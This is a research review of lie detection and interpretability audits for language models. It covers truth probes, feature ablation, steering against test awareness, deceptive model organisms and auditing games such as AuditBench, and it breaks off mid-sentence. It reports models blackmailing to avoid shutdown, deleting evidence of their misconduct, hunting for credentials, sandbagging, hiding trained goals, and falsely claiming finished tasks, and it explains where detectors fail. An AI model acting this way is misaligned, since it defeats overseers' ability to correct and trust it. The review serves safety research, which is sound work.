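BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the researchers deleted them. When they hid the word from BERT, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. So an auditor who ablates a deception feature at one layer and sees no effect has learned only about that layer and that task.

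### A truth probe split into its parts

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the same idea to a probe closer to the ones auditors use. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to judge them incorrectly, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe on layer 20 told true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then took these steps:

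1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries to split the activations into features.
2. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe's weights.
3. They ranked them again by how much a small change in each feature's activity would change the model's preference for "True" over "False".
4. They removed the features near the top of both rankings, the same number of features near the top of the probe's ranking only, or the same number of random ones, and counted how many answers changed.

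The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from garbled output. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

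An auditor who deleted these features to get the truth out of the model would have got more false answers. In a test on 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This imbalance arises partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rates also differ, with 12% of the "True" answers changing and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies that 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

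The starting accuracy of 40% also limits what we can learn about lying from the experiment. A model that knew the facts and always obeyed the instruction would have scored close to zero. The shared features influence whether this model says "True", but that doesn't establish that they influence whether it lies.

Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction does affect behaviour. Removing all of it flipped more answers than any set of 16 features did:

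| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's actual scores | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Alignment with the probe's direction is a poor guide to a feature's effect on behaviour because it ignores how active the feature is. A feature can point almost exactly along that direction but hardly ever fire, so removing it changes little. The result shows that nobody can tell from a probe's weights alone which features account for the probe's effect on behaviour, at least for this one model, layer and task. It doesn't establish the broader claim that probes read things that models ignore.

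### Features with the same description and different effects

Descriptions of features are no better than probe weights at showing which features a model acts on. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". They fired on similar texts and favoured similar output words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

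The two differed in which later features they feed into. To test whether knowing these connections helps in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer, and the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see the downstream connections. The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, though ten groups is a small test.

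The same problem came up with several features related to desperation. The researchers amplified each of them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, but only one led the model to commit blackmail. The connections of that feature suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while those of the other features suggested that they were involved in discussing it. A dictionary could likewise contain one feature for writing about deception and another for deceiving, and their descriptions could be nearly identical.

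### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the best-known use of steering in a real pre-release audit, which checked whether the model's good behaviour depended on its awareness of being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions in 100 artificial scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

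The researchers chose 14 directions. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against each direction at every token. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention a test less often. Steering against some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most directions, the model misbehaved in 1–5% of scenarios or in none, and 1% is a single scenario. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

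In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a gap in logging. Normally it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it deleted the evidence. This suggests that awareness of a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention the test.

Anthropic also steered with ten random features, and none caused any misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that the misbehaviour came from general damage to the model. The control is stronger for the ten autoencoder directions than for the four from prompt pairs, because only the autoencoder directions had the same length as the random ones. The researchers could not rule out that some directions also carry information about ethical behaviour. They also could not rule out that steering had impaired the model's reasoning,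 since the model deleted the files without weighing the decision in its text.

The effect of steering also varied between tests, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In an earlier version of the model, four of the features only weakly distinguished good from bad behaviour when the researchers did not steer it. So these features can change what the model does, but they explain little of why it behaves well in some runs and badly in others.

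Later models have shown smaller effects. Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that similar steering of Claude Opus 4.5 made it mention tests less often but hardly changed its misbehaviour. A commenter replied that steering might leave the model's awareness intact and reduce such remarks by affecting something else, such as its willingness to say controversial things. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that suppressing test awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

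A direction can also influence behaviour without predicting it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The best layer of each model gave an AUROC above 0.7, but the probe's score on a prompt barely correlated with whether the model then said it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the models it was no higher than for random directions. Yet steering four models along the probe's direction raised the average rating for such statements by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation was low partly because such statements were rare without steering, when at least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated zero.

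### Why steering results are hard to read

Steering that works on average can fail on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering worked on only some of these sets, and that it pushed the model the wrong way on some prompts. Braun found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. He suggests that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

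The effect of steering a feature depends on the strength of the intervention as well as its direction. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. During the search, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, as expected if the feature was a cause. But amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model then recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and strong amplification reduced it. An auditor who tried only one strength could conclude that such a feature promotes misconduct, prevents it or has no effect.

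Steering can also change behaviour through an unexpected mechanism. Steering the same model with directions for calm and relaxed emotions made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because it deliberated less before acting. Directions for frustration and paranoia made such actions less likely. A change in behaviour after steering therefore doesn't establish that the direction represents that behaviour, or anything obviously related to it.

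A direction can also predict a behavior even when removing it barely changes that behavior. A small forum study, *Emotion and authorization steering*, found directions that predicted whether a model was cheating, then subtracted them from the model's activations as it wrote. In five of six comparisons, the rate of cheating changed by less than 10 percentage points, whereas steering with other directions changed it by up to 52 points. With only 30 to 50 samples in each condition, these results rule out a large, consistent effect but not a modest one.

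Such failures may occur partly because the signs of a behaviour in finished text differ from what leads up to it. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that features that detect a behaviour in text the model has already written poorly predict what it will do next. Separate probes, trained on intermediate reasoning steps to predict the eventual behaviour, identified the most likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy and gave better steering directions. Auditors who steer a model towards honesty to make it confess may likewise need a different direction from the one their lie detector reads.

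### Swaps prove little without a limit on the map

Swaps avoid some of these problems because the copied values come from a real run of the model. Suppose an auditor suspects that one part of the activation holds the decision to lie. They could copy that part from a run where the model answers honestly about Paris into a run where it lies about Rome. If the model then tells the truth about Rome, the part carried something like honesty. If it starts talking about Paris, the part carried the answer about Paris instead.

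The auditor still has to specify which part of the activation to copy. Researchers usually use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that transforms the activation so that the feature occupies a few coordinates. They replace those coordinates with the ones from the other run and convert the result back into an activation. With a linear φ, this swaps the activation's values along a few directions, but φ has to be non-linear if the model encodes deception in a more complicated way.

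Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can't fail if there is no limit on φ. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map φ makes the network respond to swaps exactly as the algorithm would. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation produces each possible answer. A flexible enough φ can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply an activation that produces that answer. The network can therefore pass the test even when φ, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

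They also found such maps in practice, using small language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm for this task first checks the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the models matched this algorithm perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

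A researcher with a flexible enough map could find an "intention to deceive" in a network that has learned nothing. The strength of the evidence from a swap therefore depends on the assumption about how the model encodes the feature. If the model encodes deception linearly, a successful swap with a linear map is informative. If it doesn't, the researcher needs a more flexible map, and each increase in flexibility makes a successful swap weaker evidence. One safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, and to discount the original result if the swap succeeds there too.

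Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem relies on extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing a map on very different inputs might therefore rule out some empty matches. Their own maps worked on held-out sentences, but those sentences came from the same narrow task as the training data.

### Can a detector do without a causal link?

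A lie detector could be useful even if the feature it reads doesn't cause the model to lie, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. If the feature appears whenever the model lies and at no other time, it doesn't matter to an auditor that deleting it wouldn't stop the lies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept that when steering fails, this weakens claims about what causes the behaviour but doesn't refute the feature's use for detection.

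Nanda's standard, that a method should work on a measurable task, leads to the same conclusion. By that standard, the probes from Hollinsworth and colleagues need no causal test, because they detected hidden-goal lies well in most of the models, even though they weren't trained on such lies.

The argument for requiring a causal link is that a detector must also catch deception that no test set includes. A by-product of lying can disappear when the model lies in a new way or after further training, because the lie doesn't depend on it. If the model can't deceive without the feature, a detector that reads it will work on new kinds of deception too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues similarly hold that an observed pattern of behaviour can be enough to justify monitoring or further investigation, but that a safety case that must remain reliable in unfamiliar conditions needs causal evidence.

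That argument needs a stronger result than most causal tests provide. Steering can show that a feature produces a behaviour, but not whether the model can also produce it in other ways. Ablation is more relevant, but it supports the argument only if it stops nearly all of the behaviour. Removing the whole truth direction from Gemma flipped only 18% of its answers. This is good evidence that the direction has some influence, but it is no evidence that a model would need the direction in order to lie.

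Researchers have come much closer to showing this for refusal than for deception. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing a direction from several open-weight models made them stop refusing harmful requests but barely changed their scores on general tests. A comparable result for deception would have to cover many kinds of lie and omission, in models that learned to deceive in different ways.

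Even then, the link between the feature and the model's behavior might not last. While studying Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). A developer who relied on such a link would have to retest it after each update, as they would a probe's accuracy.

Experiments could show whether causal tests help auditors choose better detectors. Researchers could take several probes that are equally accurate on prompted lies, ablate each probe's direction in turn, and measure how much less the model lies. They could then compare the probes' accuracy on lies that a model was fine-tuned to tell. If the probes with larger causal effects detected these lies better, auditors could use causal tests to choose among detectors without examples of the lies they fear.

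## Do the test models really lie, and do they resemble the models that matter?

All the evidence on trained lies comes from models whose statements somebody labelled as lies or as honest. Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose that a share e of the supposed lies are sincere, and that a perfect detector scores these like honest answers. Its measured recall is then 1 − e and its measured AUROC is 1 − e/2. If e is 30%, it appears to miss 30% of lies and has an AUROC of 0.85. Wrong labels can also hide a detector's failure, because it can score well by separating two groups of answers even if neither group contains a lie.

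### Why sound labels are hard to get

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. One obstacle is that a plan and a habit can produce the same behaviour. They discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decisions. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. The summaries would look the same whether it was planning to get the bias past the monitor or had only picked up harsher wording for some applicants.

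A test model may also be role-playing rather than lying. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also narrated how it snapped to attention and kept its voice steady. MASK counts this reply as dishonest, though the model may have been writing a scene for a reader who knows it is fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt most probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher, but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real users.

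A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt changed the model's belief about its identity. Gemini might instead have been following its system prompt, but a prompt to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This comparison isn't conclusive, because telling the model that it is Qwen may be a firmer instruction than asking it to pretend.

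The test that compares a statement with what the model says under no pressure classifies Gemini's "I am Qwen" as a lie, because Gemini normally says something else. But if Smith and colleagues are right, the statement is an honest mistake, and a detector that correctly doesn't flag it is scored as having missed a lie.

Labeling responses by the model's written reasoning avoids some of this guesswork, since a written plan to mislead leaves little doubt about the model's intent. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan. It also can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of text about deception, because every example labeled deceptive contains such text.

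### Checking that a model believes the opposite

Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues verify the belief in the model's written reasoning and leave the final answer uninformative, but their test set is still limited to lies that the written reasoning exposes.

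They surveyed seven families of open-weight models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and looked at how the makers had checked for belief:

| Family | What the model does | Evidence that it holds the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Underperforms unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Underperforms unless given a password, with other trained quirks as distractions | None beyond the behaviour |
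| AuditBench | Has one of 14 hidden behaviours and resists confessing | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Gives hints to a secret word but never says it | The word never appears in the training data, but the hints identify it |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction and denies being able to decode it | The decoded instruction never appears in the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | The test phrases never appear in the training data |
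| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | The assumption shows up on new prompts where gender matters indirectly |

Cooney and colleagues think none of these checks is good enough for testing high-confidence claims about belief. A model that fails whenever a password is missing may have learned a reflex. Sandbagging Auditing Games says that its own models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Even the Taboo models might have learned which hints to give without representing the secret word. Many of the models are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found unreliable at reporting on itself. A detector that finds no lying in these models might therefore be right, and one that flags them might be detecting something other than lying.

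Checking the written reasoning of Cooney and colleagues' own 13 models wasn't enough either, because the training text included reasoning. The models could have learned to write about a secret without the secret affecting anything else. The researchers therefore gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks in which the hidden belief is relevant but nobody asks about it. These included translations in which the grammar depends on who is speaking, for the gender models, and a hedge-fund interview puzzle that disguises a calculation in words, for the mathematics models.

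The gender models showed the trained assumption on 60% of the new tasks when built on Qwen3.5-27B and on 78% when built on Qwen3.6-27B. Earlier models did worse. One meant to assume its user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time, and the Liars' Bench model meant to assume a man did so only 49% of the time. The mathematics models did best. On 94% of the new questions, they reasoned about deliberately underperforming.

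Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, because it can often translate a sentence correctly without using the user's gender. But these percentages measure how widely a belief influences behaviour, not whether it is active during a particular denial. Also, the 94% is a count of what the models wrote in their reasoning, and their training text included similar reasoning. The four other hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, had no such test, so the only evidence for belief in those models is their written reasoning.

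Researchers could instead try to implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on documents from a fictional world in which the belief is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites evidence that beliefs implanted by fine-tuning can behave much like real knowledge, but stay brittle when they contradict basic facts about the world. Smith and colleagues point out that this method is still circular, since researchers have to test whether the model believes the documents. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can't test for it by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says, as the gender models' assumption does.

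### The mathematics model: a failed probe or an absent belief?

The mathematics model did best on Cooney's test of belief, but Hollinsworth and colleagues had the most trouble detecting its lies. Their transformer probe had an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. By the formula above, a perfect detector would also score 0.63 if 74% of the supposed lies were sincere.

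Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards thinking that the model may not believe it has the goal when simply asked about it. Other methods also struggled with this model. The activation oracle had its lowest AUROC here, 0.80, and caught only 6% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. The model's self-report also caught 6%. Such different methods would all do badly if the model's state contained little to detect. That explanation is compatible with Cooney's 94%, because the model did mathematics in those tasks but only answers questions about it in the audit.

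There is also evidence that the probe failed. Before every denial that counted as a lie, the model had revealed the goal in its reasoning. Removing that reasoning from the transcript may have removed whatever kept the belief active, but the probe reached only 0.70 even with the reasoning included. The oracle's 0.80 shows that the activations held information the probe missed.

The jump to 0.93 doesn't settle the question, because the example changed the text as well as the model's state. The transcripts with lies now contained a wrong answer to a mathematics question, followed by a denial of underperforming. The honest transcripts contained answers on other subjects, followed by true denials. A capable model could therefore detect from the text alone that something was wrong in the transcripts with lies, and the probes had been trained on falsehoods of that kind. Running the same transcripts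 through the original Qwen model, without the adapter that instilled the behaviour, would test this explanation. If the probe still scored about 0.93, the wrong answer in the text would be enough to explain the improvement.

Both explanations may be partly right. The auditor needs a better probe if the belief was present, but if it was absent, the probe correctly detected nothing and the auditor has to find a situation that makes the goal active.

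### When belief depends on the role

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs model in a way that makes its denials lies in one role and sincere in another. The model learned to imitate a second copy of Qwen, which had extra text in its prompt when the user was an enterprise customer. That text described the goal of promoting Bird Labs and included an instruction to deny having that goal. The copy had no extra text for free-tier users, so training kept the model close to its original behaviour with them.

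The transformer probe caught 94% of the enterprise denials but flagged only 2% of the free-tier ones. If an auditor counts the free-tier denials as lies too, because the model has a hidden goal whoever it is talking to, then the probe missed 98% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't count them as lies. They suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

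The goal is still in the weights. The training also taught the model to reveal its goal when a message contained a particular password. In tests, it did so for enterprise users 99 times out of 100 and for free users once, when it recited the Bird Labs instructions.

Other models' internal representations of truth also follow the role they are playing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a scripted debate in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. As the tested model switched sides, its representation of which statements were factual flipped back and forth. The paper attributes this to role-playing rather than to a deeper change in what the model knows. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's related distinction between merely playing a role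 and realising it. A model that is only playing a role may still represent the truth somewhere that a detector can read, but if it has realised the role, what it says may match what it believes, so there would be no lie to detect.

This limits any audit that doesn't know which inputs bring out the deceptive role. If one conversation in 1,000 brings it out, an auditor would need about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one. With a 2% false-positive rate, those conversations would also produce about 60 false alarms. If the cue is something auditors never think to include, such as a particular customer's name, more conversations of the same kind won't help. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that ambitious audits before release have to wait for a better understanding of personas. Monitoring a model in use doesn't require anyone to guess the cue, because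 real users supply it, but by then the model is already deceiving someone.

### How the training method changes the result

Test models with the same hidden behaviour can give different results depending on how researchers trained them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared versions of a small model that had learned the same harmless quirks by up to seven methods. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, summarise its finding as showing that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method. They then looked for something that predicts the differences.

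A reanalysis of 19 of these models used the logit lens, a tool that converts a layer's activations into predicted words. The tool was better at revealing the quirk in models that had kept more of their general ability, and its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. So fine-tuning that damages a model can make an interpretability tool look worse than it is.

A second experiment gave less consistent results. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have a medical bias, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. For models with a racial bias, a similar readout contained more words related to the bias when the model had higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For models with a gender bias, it contained fewer when the model was better at chatting (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't assume that damage to a test model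 always makes a tool look worse, or apply a standard correction for it. These are also only correlations, so they don't show that the damage caused the differences.

They compared two ways of training in a bias. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce target answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer one answer to another. DPO preserved more of the original model's abilities, particularly its medical accuracy. Moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones helped further:

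W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the model to be useful in testing.

None of these experiments tested lie detectors, but the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues used were also trained in different ways. Cooney and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on edited transcripts, whereas the Bird Labs model was trained to match the token probabilities of a prompted copy of itself. The Bird Labs lies were the easiest to detect. The training method may have contributed, but the goal was different too, so we can't tell from a single model which of the two mattered.

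Narrow training can also leave a model without one stable view of itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each. Another model sorted the answers to each question into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers that take position k, the measure of inconsistency is

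H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

H is 0 when all twenty answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions. Since e^0.69 is 2, e^H can be read as the number of equally common positions that would give the same H. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. The fine-tuned models scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Another version, trained on facts that together match Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when users asked "Who am I?" as when they asked "Who are you?"

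If a model's account of itself changes from one sample to the next, it may have no settled belief for a lie to contradict. Graham and colleagues didn't test the models that Cooney's or Hollinsworth's teams used, which may be more consistent. The two least consistent models also lost 20 and 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of their inconsistency.

Researchers don't agree on a remedy. Graham and colleagues found that mixing ordinary data into the training of politically slanted models restored their consistency. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data. In all six of their comparisons, it made a model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's.

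### Models that state official falsehoods

Some models state falsehoods even though no researcher trained them to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models from Chinese developers that often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, or make false statements about them. They chose 90 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered especially inaccurately and compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

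The censored models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they have the correct information and have learned to suppress it. Other tests support this. One dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasted a censored assistant with an unbiased one. The model's output then included many more of the facts and often attributed the false claims to a censored system. Prompting a censored model to evaluate its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as prompting an uncensored model, and linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well with less computation.

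These results show that the model can access the knowledge in some contexts, but not that it believes the truth while stating the falsehood. Its training data probably included both versions, and it may produce one or the other depending on the role it takes, as the Bird Labs model does. A trained reflex to repeat the official position would also explain the results.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions for their tests on political falsehoods, but their high scores cover only the clearest cases. They kept only answers that a judge scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deceptiveness, which excluded 81–92% of each model's answers. An auditor would also have to assess the answers in between, such as mostly accurate ones that leave out the main event.

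The falsehoods come from a developer's real training, so there is less reason to worry that a research team made the behaviour artificially easy to detect. But the behaviour was still planned, because the developer wanted the model to avoid these subjects. Casademunt and colleagues mention two cases that probably nobody intended. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't check, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks that it had not done. In such cases a reader can tell from the log that the report is false, but it is harder to work out why the model made it. Smith and colleagues think behaviour outside constructed tests often has even more possible explanations, and that much of it may be reflex.

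### What the test models can support

Cooney and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to lies that arise in other ways. Their models learned from transcripts of a prompted model, so they probably still resemble a model that is following a prompt. A deployed model could learn to lie at any stage of training, and each stage might produce different internal states. Smith and colleagues add that a detector can only generalise if different lies share a consistent mechanism. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without representing the concept anywhere, because its search finds each one separately. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour without being a feature in its activations.

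Success on each kind of test model therefore supports a different and limited claim about deception that arises unplanned:

| Test case | What a detector's success supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies | Models can represent some lies in a readable form | The model may be following an instruction or playing a role |
| Trained models without a belief check | The detector may help find similar misbehaviour | The labels may be wrong |
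| Cooney's belief-checked models | Some lies stay readable after the prompt that taught them is gone | All of them learned by imitating a prompted model |
| The Bird Labs model | A detector can tell a false denial from a true one in the same words | The auditor has to bring out the right role |
| Censored models | A detector can catch falsehoods that come from a developer's own training | The developer intended the behaviour, and the tests used only clear cases |
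| Agents' false reports | A detector can catch unplanned falsehoods when the log contradicts them | An undisclosed goal may leave nothing in the log |

Such evidence may be enough for the weak hope, because a lead only has to justify a closer look. For the strong hope, researchers would need confirmed cases of a capable model that came to deceive strategically without anyone intending it, and Smith and colleagues think researchers don't have any. They leave open whether detectors built on simpler lies would work on such a model. They object that nobody can currently test this, and that a developer is unlikely to pause a deployment because of an alarm from an untested detector.

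## What happened when auditors used these tools on models with hidden behaviour?

In most of the studies so far, researchers tested a detector on answers they had already labelled. An auditor of a new model is not told what the model is hiding. Auditing games recreate that situation. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other people or an AI agent try to identify it.

### The auditing game of 2025

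Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025. Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench*.

The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, which developers use during training to score a model's answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's team gave the model this objective. The team first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training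 might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective also helped the model pursue it.

The interpretability audit in the game used an SAE whose training data included the synthetic documents, so its success is hard to credit to the model's internals alone. The documents describe the biases in plain English, and anyone able to search them for "reward model" could have read about the biases without looking at an activation. Developers can usually search their own model's training data, but outsiders usually can't. A search also works only if some document describes the goal, and a goal that emerged during reinforcement learning might not be described in any of them.

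Two methods that need only the model's outputs also sometimes revealed the biases. When the model was asked to write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples mentioned them. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed them. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples from the first method or 25 from the second for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer.

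In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released an open version of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, then trained the model to resist interrogation. After this last step, both output-based methods almost never worked.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE trained on the original Llama, which had never seen the synthetic documents. They summed each entry's activity over the prompts from their own training set and examined the 20 most active entries. One fired where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding an unnecessary decimal place, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents about those biases. In the original Llama, though, it fires mainly on text about chemistry and technology. The researchers recognised its importance because they knew the model's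 objective. An auditor who saw an entry for technical text would have had little reason to look further, and the researchers say they are unsure whether the entry would have helped an auditor.

An auditor who has the model from before the fine-tuning may not need activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to possible next tokens. For the auditing-game model, it picked out tokens such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. "AI" also ranked near the top, which is a clue to what the biases have in common.

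### AuditBench

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench*, from February 2026, uses an AI agent as the investigator, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Its main set contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, for example, and others praise whatever Anthropic researchers propose but treat everyone else normally.

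The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used a system prompt to make a version of Claude act as a model with the hidden behaviour, interrogated it, and had another model rewrite its confessions so that they revealed nothing. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning). They trained the other half with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models confessed less often.

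The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the true behaviour. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
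| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's message, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. None of these methods needs access to the model's activations. They helped only when a second model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

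The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, owes its lead to models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of these models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and all four groups have 14 models, so it averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. A model trained on raw documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, so the tool's success may partly depend on how the researchers built these models. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a goal of its own.

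The five tools that use internals were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average result also depended on the training:

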